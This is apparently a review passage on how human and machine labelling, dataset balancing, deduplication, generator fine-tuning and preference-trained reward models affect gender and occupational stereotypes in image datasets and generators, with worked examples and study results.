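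Otterbacher interprets this as a sign of stereotypes about who does each job, but the results don't fit that explanation well. Women held 56.1% of US bartending jobs, so there should have been no gender difference for bartenders, yet bartending was one of the two jobs with a clear difference. Only 14.1% of police officers were women, so there should have been a difference for police, but none appeared. A general tendency to associate words like "strong" with men would fit the results better. There was one photograph per combination of job, race and gender, so the tags may also have simply suited some of the men pictured.

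In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) used 597 portraits that gave no sign of occupation. Everyone pictured wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression, against a white background. The researchers asked 107 workers in India and 116 in the United States for ten words or two-word phrases that "best describe the image content". About half of the responses went beyond what was visible and included at least one guess or opinion about the person, such as "calm", "diligent" or "beautiful".

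American workers mentioned gender in 74% of their responses, compared with 68% for Indian workers, and referred to emotions more often. Indian workers made judgments slightly more often, in 26% of responses compared with 22%.

The annotator's gender may also matter. White American men used at least one guess or opinion for 82% of the white women they described, but for only 48% of the white men. For white American women, the figures were 61% and 57%. This contrast is uncertain because the men contributed only 286 responses, or about 36 for each of the eight combinations of race and gender. It also conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which white men who saw the popular tags used more subjective words for other white men than for everyone else. Recruiting a different mix of annotators would probably change the descriptions, but these studies don't show in which direction.

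Neither experiment counted how often workers named the job. That would be the most useful measure for an image generator, because it learns different things from the same photograph if the caption is "smiling woman in uniform" or "firefighter". Otterbacher (2018) raises the possibility that software will learn to connect the word "engineer" with white men if describers use it for them but list only visible details for everyone else.

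Otterbacher and colleagues recommend asking annotators for something narrower, such as two concrete observations and two demographic characteristics. They also suggest asking for fewer tags, since guesses about character and mood tended to come late in the list and made up only 3–5% of first tags. They didn't test either change. Christoforou, Orphanou and colleagues (2024) evaluated a related approach that combines multiple-choice questions with free tags to identify stereotypes in the annotations.

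### Labelling gender and occupation

Multiple-choice labels leave less room for interpretation than captions, but annotators still have to guess when a picture is unclear. Kay and colleagues dropped "firefighter" from their study of image search because three annotators reached a majority on only 64% of the pictures. Most showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some annotators frequently marked as male. A count based on such labels would partly measure what gender people expect firefighters to be.

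Garcia and colleagues tried to limit this kind of guessing by showing workers only the part of the image containing the person when asking about age and gender. They revealed the full scene later, when asking about emotion and activity. Three workers labelled each person, and all three agreed on gender in 92.5% of cases. Of the 84 workers who answered a survey about themselves, 57% were men and 74% came from the United States.

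High agreement among annotators suggests that the labels for clear pictures are reliable, but it doesn't rule out a shared stereotype. If all three annotators assume that a woman in a helmet is a man, they will agree perfectly and the majority vote will be wrong. Adding more annotators who share that assumption won't help, but an "unsure" option might if they use it.

Occupation is even harder to label. Kay and colleagues considered asking annotators whether the person in a picture did the job, for example when a photograph showed a hairdresser and a client, but decided against it because annotators would implicitly be judging whether someone of that gender could be a hairdresser. A curator who removes irrelevant pictures faces the same difficulty. A man next to a hospital bed may be a nurse, a doctor or a visitor, and a curator who rules out "nurse" too quickly will remove a picture that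 goes against the stereotype.

Better labels can't make up for a lack of pictures of some groups. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), researchers relabelled people in Open Images, a collection of photographs from Flickr. The new labels were slightly more balanced, but most of the people still had a masculine appearance. The researchers selected only images in which the original annotators had marked a person, so any bias in who those annotators noticed could have carried over.

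### FHIBE and collecting with a target

The strongest case for human curation comes from projects that set out to collect varied pictures instead of annotating images found on the web. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes one such project, Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories.

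Sony hired companies to recruit adults, who submitted photographs of themselves. Everyone pictured had to sign a consent form and can withdraw at any time without losing the payment. Sony required payment of at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment was 12 times that. Each participant could submit up to ten pictures, and photographs taken within a week of each other had to show different clothes, places and times of day. Participants stated their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so annotators didn't have to guess them.

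Sony recruited people for its image collection, aiming for roughly equal numbers across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. It ended up with too many young people and too many people of African and Asian ancestry, but the collection is approximately balanced by pronouns, according to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. In COCO, where people annotated existing pictures instead of recruiting subjects to fill targets, women were a third of the people with a gender label.

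Even so, FHIBE balances the people it includes but not their jobs. Its detailed labels cover poses, objects and surroundings but not occupations, so a collection with equal numbers of women and men could still show mostly male engineers. To weaken occupational stereotypes, a similar project would need targets for the numbers of women and men in each job and a way to confirm participants' occupations.

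Confirming who is in a photograph could be difficult. Sony removed 3,848 pictures after finding signs that the submitter might not be the person shown. It had paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that this attracted fraud. A project that paid extra for photographs of women engineers would create the same incentive.

FHIBE's main use is to test other systems. Xiang and colleagues had CLIP choose a description for each picture from a set that included gendered and gender-neutral options. It chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of people with he/him pronouns but only 38% of those with she/her pronouns, as if a man were the default person. They also tested BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images. It got pronouns wrong five times as often for people who use she/her, and its guesses about occupations included stereotypes related to gender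 and ancestry. Developers who replace human describers with such a model would therefore replace the describers' stereotypes with the model's.

Sony doesn't allow anyone to train AI systems on FHIBE, except to detect or reduce bias. It also wouldn't be a good general training set. The people are usually close to the camera and near the centre of the frame, and FHIBE scored 70 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 86 for COCO and 151 for a subset of Open Images.

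### Why people usually curate small sets

The first version of Stable Diffusion trained on 2.3 billion images, more than 200,000 times as many as FHIBE contains. Sony collected 28,703 pictures to get FHIBE's final 10,318, at an average of $10.75 for each picture collected. It spent about $450,000 more on checks, legal work and a data platform, not counting the work of 25 staff. At $10.75 each, 2.3 billion pictures would cost about $25 billion. Pictures of objects are cheaper. Xiang and colleagues cite a collection that cost $1.08 per image, but even at that price the total would be about $2.5 billion.

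Working on pictures that already exist costs less. Otterbacher and colleagues paid American workers 30 cents per image for ten tags, and the median response took two minutes. At that rate, tagging 2.3 billion images would cost $690 million and take roughly 38,000 years of full-time work. If reviewers only accepted or rejected each image, at two seconds apiece, the work would take about 640 years, which a large company could divide among a few thousand people. But someone who sees one picture at a time can't tell whether the collection has too few women engineers. Reviewers need software or a spreadsheet to keep count, and they need to know what the count should be.

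Because of these costs, developers usually leave the main collection to automated filters and use people for small sets. A test set needs only enough pictures to estimate how a system behaves, while a generator's training data must include examples of nearly everything it may have to draw. A small training set can also have a large effect if the model is trained on it last, as with the images Meta selected by hand for Emu. But Meta selected those images for quality, which doesn't ensure a balance of men and women among the engineers shown.

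People could also focus on the images that matter for the stereotype. Reviewing 1,000 images for each of the 575 occupations in the audit by Girrbach and colleagues would cost about $172,500 at 30 cents per image, less than Sony spent on collecting pictures for FHIBE. That doesn't include the cost of finding more pictures of women engineers when the scrape has too few, and curators would still have to decide which other differences to even out. Hendricks points out that a perfectly balanced dataset isn't feasible, because every combination of things that appear together would have to be balanced.

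None of these studies trained one generator on hand-picked images and another on automatically filtered ones, then compared their images of occupations. Such a comparison would need image sets of the same size and captions of similar quality, since hand-picked images usually have better captions. It would also need one group of curators with a gender target and another without, because FHIBE and COCO suggest that the target matters more than whether people do the curating.

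## Balancing a dataset on purpose, with human or machine labels

Balancing changes a training set until it meets a target, such as half women and half men in every occupation. A person or a program first labels the perceived gender and occupation of each person pictured. The developer then counts the women and men in each occupation and drops, adds or reweights pictures. OpenAI similarly reweighted DALL-E 2's training data, but aimed only to restore the mix that existed before filtering.

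### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of engineers, 200 of women and 800 of men, and the target is parity.

| Method | Women | Men | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 600 pictures of men | 200 | 200 | Loses 60% of the engineers |
| Add 600 pictures of women | 800 | 800 | The scrape may not contain that many |
| Count each woman four times | 200 (counting as 800) | 800 | The model sees the same 200 women again and again |

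A different target can reverse the effect. Women held 14.6% of US civil engineering jobs in the figures the Rutgers team used. A developer who balanced these pictures to match that share would drop about 63 pictures of women and none of men.

Real labellers also make mistakes. Suppose one is wrong about 50 of the 1,000 pictures, so it is 95% accurate. The developer sorts the pictures into a "women" pile and a "men" pile, keeps the whole smaller pile, and picks an equal number at random from the larger one. The true share of women in the balanced set is then

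(women's share of the "women" pile + women's share of the "men" pile) / 2

The result depends heavily on whose pictures the labeller gets wrong.

| The 50 mistakes | "Women" pile | "Men" pile | True share of women after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men labelled as women | 250 | 750 | 40.0% |
| 40 men and 10 women (5% of each) | 230 | 770 | 42.0% |
| 10 men and 40 women | 170 | 830 | 49.5% |
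| 50 women labelled as men | 150 | 850 | 52.9% |

In the first row, only 200 of the 250 pictures in the "women" pile show women, so the share is (80% + 0%) / 2, or 40%. Mislabelled men distort the share more than mislabelled women because the "women" pile is so small. Equal error rates don't cancel out, since 5% of 800 men is four times as many pictures as 5% of 200 women. If the developer checks the result with the same labeller, the measured share will be exactly 50% in every row. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) reports the same problem in audits of generators, where the error in a measured gender split depends on the classifier's accuracy for each gender, not just its average accuracy.

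The last row can hide another kind of skew, even though it looks almost harmless. Suppose the 50 women the labeller missed are the ones wearing helmets. They made up a quarter of the women engineers before balancing but only about 6% afterwards, because the developer treated them as surplus men. The set now has enough women, but few of them wear helmets.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. In the first row, a hand check would show that a fifth of the "women" pile are men. Making that pile 62.5% of the balanced set, instead of 50%, would bring the true share of women to 50% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) develops a general method for using such error probabilities, and warns that treating unreliable labels as correct when balancing can make a selection less fair.

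### Human labels in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million pictures, sorted under English nouns, that researchers have used widely to train image-recognition software. It includes 2,832 categories of people. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues had people label perceived gender, skin colour and age in some of these categories and designed a tool to balance them.

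The team first cut the list of categories. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 names as offensive or sensitive. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each of the rest, and the team kept the 158 with high ratings. A category like "philanthropist" is a poor label for a photograph because nothing visible separates a philanthropist from anyone else. The team then sampled 100 pictures from each of the 139 categories that had at least that many, for a total of 13,900.

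Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw each picture with the category's name and definition. They marked everyone who looked like a member of the category and then chose "male", "female" or "unsure" for gender. Yang and colleagues excluded workers who did badly on test questions with known answers. They kept asking more workers until at least two agreed on each label. Two workers were enough for 70.8% of the pictures and four for 97.3%. The workers made 109,545 judgements in total.

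Women were underrepresented overall, though some categories showed mostly women. "Unsure" labels were rare except in pictures that hid the usual cues, such as those of scuba divers (16.5%).

The balancing tool removes pictures of the overrepresented group until a category matches a target the user chooses. The user might want equal numbers to train software that works equally well for women and men, or census proportions to reflect a real occupation. Yang and colleagues estimated that the tool could equalise gender in 131 of the 139 categories, and they demonstrated it on "programmer".

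The researchers decided not to release the labels, because a wrong label could distress the person in the photograph. To stop users from working out the labels from what it removes, the tool withholds a tenth of the smaller group and refuses any request that includes a group with fewer than ten labelled pictures. These rules make the balanced sets small. If 10 of the 100 labelled programmers were women, the tool would return 9 women and 9 men.

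Yang and colleagues also note that the tool balances only one attribute at a time, since balancing gender and skin colour together would leave too few pictures. They add that without individual labels, researchers can't use the data to test whether software makes more mistakes on women. They considered collecting more pictures of underrepresented groups but expected search engines to return the same skewed results.

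Careful labelling also can't restore pictures that earlier annotators rejected. ImageNet's makers had asked workers to confirm that each picture matched its category, and Yang and colleagues note that stereotypes can affect the answers. The new labelling task carried the same risk. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on the balanced pictures, so their study provides no evidence about how much balancing would change a model.

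### Machine labels in CLIP's training data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 models on balanced data. Labelling a billion image–text pairs by hand was not feasible, so they used an image classifier to look for gender and occupation in each picture and a program to search the caption for words that name them.

They kept the two sets of labels separate because each has gaps. In one example, the classifier found neither a gender nor a job, but the caption read "female judge sentencing". In another, the classifier labelled a sleeping doctor as a woman, while the caption described the doctor as male.

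The study distinguishes two kinds of bias. Representation bias is the distance between a group's share of the data and its target share. Association bias, for a given occupation, is

| P(occupation given a man) − P(occupation given a woman) |

If 3% of the pictures of men show engineers and 1% of the pictures of women do, the association bias for engineers is two percentage points. A dataset with equal numbers of women and men can still have a large association bias, the kind of bias that corresponds to an occupational stereotype.

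Their algorithm gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1 and uses it as the chance of keeping that example. For a target of half women and pictures of one person each, it looks for weights that satisfy, for every occupation,

sum of q × (s − 0.5) over the pictures of that occupation ≈ 0

where s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Each of the 200 women engineers in the example above contributes +0.5q and each of the 800 men −0.5q. If the women keep a weight of 1, the men need an average weight of 0.25, which amounts to dropping 600 of them. The algorithm does this for all the occupations at once while changing the weights as little as possible. It kept about 90% of the data, probably because most web pictures don't show anyone in a labelled occupation.

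Balancing reduced both kinds of bias, but its timing affected them differently. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained some models on balanced data first and the original data afterwards, and others in reverse. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data the model saw, even when that was only 10% of the training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whichever came first. This suggests that a short final round on balanced pictures probably won't remove an occupational stereotype from a CLIP model, and the study recommends using balanced data from the start.

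A model might also learn a stereotype indirectly. It could associate pilots with men, even if half the pilots in the data are women, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. So the researchers also tried to remove the correlation between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced representation bias but made association bias worse than simple balancing did. They think the extra requirements competed with the ones about occupations, since no set of weights could satisfy them all.

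They also trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples with and without balancing. To measure its associations, they showed it one random picture of a woman and one of a man and recorded which picture the model matched to a given job. With balancing, for the occupation with the largest gap, the difference between how often the model chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more varied photographs. On the first set, this means the model chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of about 69%.

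Between 72% and 88% of the gap therefore remained. Labelling errors and indirect associations that the balancing missed could explain some of this. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call balancing "insufficient" on its own. It didn't make SigLIP worse at other tasks, and accuracy on a standard classification test rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%. Earlier CLIP models had become worse at matching pictures with captions, apparently because balancing removed many pictures of people.

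### Deduplication with and without a fairness rule

Web scrapes contain many nearly identical pictures, and removing them can halve the cost of training. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects gender bias by comparing two automated methods designed for different goals.

Both methods use a CLIP model to group similar pictures into clusters, find sets of near-duplicates within each cluster, and keep one picture from each set. The ordinary method, SemDeDup, keeps the picture least typical of its cluster. Earlier tests found that a random choice works about as well, so developers can choose by another criterion with little loss in performance.

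FairDeDup removes duplicate pictures in a way that keeps a more varied set of people. Slyman and colleagues wrote 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. For each cluster of similar pictures, the program tracks how well the pictures it has kept match each description. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the picture closest to the description with the poorest match so far. If it has kept few women in a cluster of doctors, it will tend to choose a woman next. It treats each cluster separately so that extra women among the nurses can't make up for missing women among the doctors.

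The researchers cut LAION-400M by half with each method and trained a CLIP model on each version. They tested how often each model recognised the correct category for people who looked masculine or feminine, across 52 categories that include occupations. In a separate test, they ran both methods on the test pictures, which had human labels.

| | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
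| Average gender gap in recognition (points) | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Largest gap in any category (points) | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| People labelled as feminine, non-binary or other | 32.92% | 31.91% | 32.29% |

Ordinary deduplication widened the gender gap, and the fairness rule partly reversed this. With only one model per dataset, the differences in the average gap are small enough to be chance, and the largest gap depends on a single category. The evidence in the last row is stronger, because Slyman and colleagues repeated that test with ten random clusterings and the difference between the two methods was statistically significant. FairDeDup recovered a little over a third of the share that SemDeDup had lost.

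The program couldn't do much more, because it chooses only between near-duplicates. If the clustering puts male dancers in one cluster and female dancers in another, the program can't balance them. The CLIP model that compares pictures with descriptions may also reflect stereotypes about what a woman looks like.

### Fine-tuning generators towards a target

CLIP models don't generate images, so these results provide little direct evidence about how image generators depict engineers. Several teams have tried to balance a generator by fine-tuning it, which means training it further after its main training.

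Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, train Stable Diffusion 1.5 using images it generates, rather than a balanced set of training pictures. The model generates a batch of 24 images for an occupation, and a classifier estimates the gender of each face. If the batch has too few women, the program picks the images that need the least change and trains the model to produce women in their place. The training also penalises unnecessary changes to the rest of the picture. They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others.

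In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two image generators on synthetic pictures. They combined 170 professions with genders, ethnicities, ages and settings to write about 89,000 prompts, split almost equally between women and men, and had Stable Diffusion XL produce an image for each. They fine-tuned with or without the words for gender and ethnicity in the captions. Nobody had to label gender in the training images, because the prompts already specified it.

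In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki also made synthetic pictures for 21 professions. They trained 12 small add-ons for Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders. For each new image, a program picks one of the 12 at random.

| | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Average split between the larger and smaller gender | 84 to 16 | 62 to 38 |
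| Esposito and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, captions without gender | Women, all prompts together | 31% | 61% |
| The same, captions with gender | Women, all prompts together | 31% | 47% |
| Esposito and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL, captions without gender | Women, all prompts together | 32% | 38% |
| The same, captions with gender | Women, all prompts together | 32% | 31% |
| AlDahoul and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL | Typical split for a profession or trait | 90 to 10 | 53 to 47 |

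(The splits in the first and last rows are conversions of the gaps and standard deviations that the papers report.)

The 62 to 38 split may overstate how far Shen and colleagues were from parity, because they generated 60 images per occupation, and in samples of that size even a perfectly balanced generator would show an average split of about 55 to 45. Tuning for gender and race together brought the split to 58 to 42.

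The figures from Esposito and colleagues are harder to interpret because they pool all the prompts. A generator that showed only women as nurses and only men as engineers could still reach 47% women overall. Under their fairness measure, the number of women divided by the number of men, 61% women is also a bigger improvement than 47%, although 47% is closer to parity. The captions clearly mattered, because the share of women rose more in both generators when the captions left gender out, as the findings of Seshadri and colleagues on captions would predict. It is unclear why Stable Diffusion XL barely changed.

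AlDahoul and colleagues came closest to parity, including for professions they hadn't used in tuning, such as accountant and firefighter. But they trained each add-on to draw one gender, and their program picks add-ons at random, choosing a female one half the time, so the result is weak evidence of what the generator itself associates with "firefighter". They also found that women and men were equally common in a sample of LAION pictures, yet Stable Diffusion XL showed men in 65% of its images for "a photo of a person".

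When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the network that draws the picture, it sometimes learned to produce faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and people would see as the other. Tuning the component that interprets the prompt worked nearly as well, and they recommend doing that instead. *LightFair* (2025) also tunes this component, and its images for 16 prompts from real users stayed almost the same as before. According to *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), many methods that increase the number of women doctors overcorrect, so the model has trouble drawing a man even when the prompt explicitly asks for a male doctor.

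All these methods require access to the generator's internals. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) points out that this makes them hard to apply to closed commercial models, so in practice the companies that own those models would have to do the balancing.

### Does the labeller or the target explain the gains?

Machine labels can be as accurate as human ones on easy pictures. The software that Esposito and colleagues used to measure their results agreed with manual gender labels on 99.9% of 750 images, but Pew's software agreed with people on only 88% of real search results. The type of picture may matter more than whether a person or a program labels it, although the two studies used different software. Both tests also count human labels as correct, so they can't be used to find mistakes that people and software share. People have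 an advantage on unusual pictures because they can find the relevant person without a face detector. Yang and colleagues avoided face detectors because one that worked better for some groups would have distorted their counts.

Software labelling is much cheaper than human labelling and can cover far more pictures. Yang and colleagues labelled 13,900 pictures by hand, while Girrbach and colleagues used software to label the people in 108 million. Otterbacher's team paid 30 cents per image for ten tags. At that rate, those 108 million pictures would cost about $32 million, though a gender label alone should be cheaper. FairDeDup's selection step took about an hour on one 32-processor machine, after a longer step that converted the pictures into numbers. The fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues took 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

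No experiment in this group balanced the same pictures to the same target with human labels and then with machine labels. Indirect evidence suggests that the gains came mainly from the target. SemDeDup and FairDeDup used the same CLIP model on the same pictures and differed only in the rule for choosing between duplicates. Esposito and colleagues and AlDahoul and colleagues raised the share of women without anyone labelling gender in the training images. Their prompts supplied the labels instead, much as a written rule does for constructed preference labels. Shen and colleagues used the same method to pursue a different target, 25% older people. The average share reached 24.8%, compared with 14.7% in the version they had tuned only for gender and race.

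In the worked example, even the worst of the four labellers in the table raised women's share of the engineers from 20% to 40%, two thirds of the way to parity. A perfect labeller with no target would have left it at 20%. Better labels matter for the last ten points and for which women remain in the data. A developer with a limited budget for human work would therefore do better to have people check samples of the machine's labels, especially pictures of workers in helmets and uniforms, than to have them label everything.

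## What reward models learn from human choices

Balancing a dataset by gender requires a gender label for each person pictured, whereas a preference label records only which of two images someone preferred. A reward model trained on preference labels can still give a man a higher "quality" score than a woman in the same job, and a developer who selects images by that score will then favour the man without intending to.

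Researchers have found this pattern in several widely used reward models. It is much less clear that the pattern comes from people's choices, because many reward models start out as CLIP, which already associates jobs with genders.

### Three collections of choices

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app that collects choices from people who want to make pictures. A user writes a prompt, sees two generated images, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The app keeps replacing the rejected image with a new one until the user changes the prompt. The team found its users through social media and trained a scorer, PickScore, on their choices.

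For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 annotators and 7 quality checkers, 25 men and 32 women in all. For most of the dataset, known as HPDv2, an annotator ranked four images made from the same prompt, which gives six pairwise choices. The instructions were to balance fit to the prompt with visual quality and, if these conflicted, to rank the more attractive and better-rendered image higher. The researchers describe the dataset as designed to eliminate bias, by which they mean repeated style words in prompts, such as artists' names, and a reliance on images from one family of generators. They did not try to balance the gender of the people shown.

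*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the third collection, made with a professional annotation company. Annotators rated each image for fit to the prompt, realism and overall quality, ticked boxes for any problems, and then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt.

| Scorer | Who chose | Prompts | Comparisons | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 4,375 users of a web app | 37,523 | 583,747 | CLIP |
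| HPS v2 | 57 paid staff | about 108,000 | 798,090 | CLIP |
| ImageReward | Annotators from a company | 8,878 | 136,892 | BLIP |

These collections remain in use. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a later version of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs. *HPSv3* (2025) extends HPDv2 with images from newer generators and real photographs. It includes only photographs that an aesthetic predictor placed in the top 10% of their category, so software now chooses some of the pictures that people compare.

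Of the three papers, only ImageReward asked annotators to look for social harm. Annotators could tick a box for images that violated protected groups, but they ticked it for none, although 3,360 of the prompts were about people. This isn't very surprising, because a picture of one male engineer does no harm by itself. The stereotype lies in the proportion of men across many pictures, which a box attached to a single image can't record.

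### From choices to a score

All three scorers rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the results of pairwise contests into ratings. If images A and B have scores s(A) and s(B) for the same prompt, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P(chosen image beats rejected image), which raises the scores of images like the chosen ones and lowers the scores of images like the rejected ones. Pick-a-Pic treats a tie as half a win for each image.

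PickScore and HPS v2 score an image by CLIP's similarity between the prompt and the image, multiplied by a constant. Training adjusts an existing CLIP model so that these similarities fit people's choices. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model trained on captioned images.

Suppose annotators compare equally good pictures of a man and a woman for the prompt "engineer" and choose the man twice as often. This is very roughly the preference that Kay and colleagues found for jobs strongly dominated by one gender. The formula fits these choices best when the man's picture scores ln 2, or about 0.69 points, higher. Sharper focus could also raise an image's score by 0.69 points, and the score alone doesn't show whether gender or focus raised it.

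Scoring can also amplify people's preferences. In this example, people chose the man two times out of three, but software that keeps the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal images will keep the one showing the man every time. The effect is weaker with real images because they also differ in other ways.

Annotators may favour images of men without caring about gender. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3. Higher guidance also tends to raise the share of men in images of male-dominated jobs, as Kim and colleagues found in FLUX.2. Someone who always picks the crisper picture could therefore choose more male engineers, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn to score images of men higher.

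Such influences can affect choices more easily when the two images are close in quality. Two annotators agreed on 78% of the comparisons in the HPDv2 test set, and they agreed less often when the two image generators were of similar quality. In the ImageReward data, agreement between annotators averaged 65%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

People rarely get to choose between a woman and a man for the most stereotyped jobs. If 95% of the engineers in a generator's images are men, fewer than one in ten random pairs of those images shows a woman and a man. The other pairs contain no direct evidence about which gender people prefer, so the reward model may largely keep whatever its starting model learned from web captions. The training on human choices is also limited. PickScore took less than an hour on eight graphics processors, and HPS v2 left 12 of CLIP's 32 image layers unchanged.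 The CLIP model behind HPS v2 had trained on two billion LAION captions, and in the comparison by Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, a collection of that size was associated with more gender skew.

### How the scorers rate women and men in the same job

The most thorough audit so far is *Bias at the End of the Score* by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026). They tested PickScore, HPS and ImageReward alongside CLIP and VQAScore, two scorers that did not learn from preference labels. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an image shows the text.

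The team applied these scorers to counterfactual image sets, groups of near-identical images that differ mainly in the gender or race of the person shown. CausalFace contains plain faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in settings that include workplaces. Matched images may also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details.

For every combination of scorer, image set and prompt, the researchers fitted a regression:

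score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

They first rescaled the scores so that each scorer had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each image set. β₂ is the average score for images of women minus the average score for images of men. For the prompt "a photo of an engineer", a β₂ of −0.5 would mean that images of women scored, on average, half a standard deviation lower than images of men. If the scores measured only image quality, and the images were equally good, β₂ would be close to zero for every prompt.

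It was not, and occupations stood out. Besides jobs, the prompts included words such as "honest", "powerless" and "seductive". On CausalFace, an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named occupations. This is less striking if most of the prompts named jobs. If three quarters did, chance alone would put 22 or 23 in the top 30.

The pattern was weaker on SocialCounterfactuals. Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that uniforms and backgrounds partly override the effect of gender. This is plausible, because a picture that clearly shows a nurse at work gives the scorer more information about the person's job than a face does. Generated pictures of workers usually include such clues, so results from bare faces may overstate the gap in those pictures.

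The gaps also tended to follow the US workforce, with scorers rating men higher for male-dominated jobs and women higher for female-dominated ones. But men still scored higher in a substantial number of majority-female jobs, while women did not score higher in majority-male jobs. Gupta and Brown's counts for Stable Diffusion suggested a similar default to men.

Selecting images by a score that favours the majority gender in an occupation exaggerates that majority, even if the score differences are exactly proportional to labour statistics. Suppose 60% of workers in a job are women and the scorer rates pictures of women slightly higher for it. Given two otherwise equal pictures, one of a woman and one of a man, software that keeps the higher-scoring one would keep the picture of the woman every time, and nearly 100% of the selected images would show women.

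### Optimising an image for its score

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when software changes an image to raise its score. They used a method called ReNO, which adjusts the random noise the generator starts from without changing the generator itself. ReNO makes 100 adjustments, each of which should raise the score a little.

The prompts described 15 jobs without naming a gender or race, for example "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The researchers wanted to start from images of women and men of four racial groups, but the generators rarely produced these from such prompts, so they searched for noise that would make the neutral prompt produce, say, a Black woman doctor. Before and after the optimisation, a CLIP model labelled each image by its similarity to photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race.

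Optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39% of the images of women into images labelled as men, and optimising for CLIP turned more than 26%. Race changed even more often, with 89% of non-White people becoming White with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP.

Part of the gender result may come from the generators rather than the scorers. The researchers had to search for unusual noise to get a woman in some of these jobs, so almost any change to that noise might make the generator return to its default of a man. They addressed this concern for race by optimising for a lower score instead. Non-White people then kept their original labels more often, so a drift towards the default can't fully explain the race result, though it may still partly explain the gender result.

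When the prompt stated a gender, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

### How much do human choices add?

CLIP's figure of 26% shows that a scorer trained without preference labels can still turn women into men. The 13-point gap between CLIP's figure and ImageReward's 39% isn't necessarily due to human choices. ImageReward started from BLIP, not CLIP, so the two scorers may have differed before anyone ranked an image. ReNO also multiplies ImageReward's score by 1 and CLIP's by 0.01. These weights help offset the scores' different ranges but don't guarantee that both scorers influence the images equally.

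PickScore and HPS would make a better comparison because both started as CLIP models. If people's choices were the main source of the shift towards men, these two should show it at least as strongly as CLIP does. But Abdel Magid and colleagues single out ImageReward and CLIP for turning women into men, which suggests that preference training doesn't always add to this bias and may sometimes reduce it. However, they also cite an analysis that found non-neutral gender preferences in the labels used to train both PickScore and HPS.

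A direct test would score the same counterfactual images with one CLIP model before and after preference training. The change in β₂ for each occupation would be the contribution of the preference data, including any skew in the images people chose between. None of these studies ran this test for occupations.

### Attractive faces

The closest available evidence comes from a study of faces that were not linked to occupations. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

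Of the two real photographs in a set, participants tended to rank the one with the more attractive face higher, even when the instructions mentioned only quality. The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

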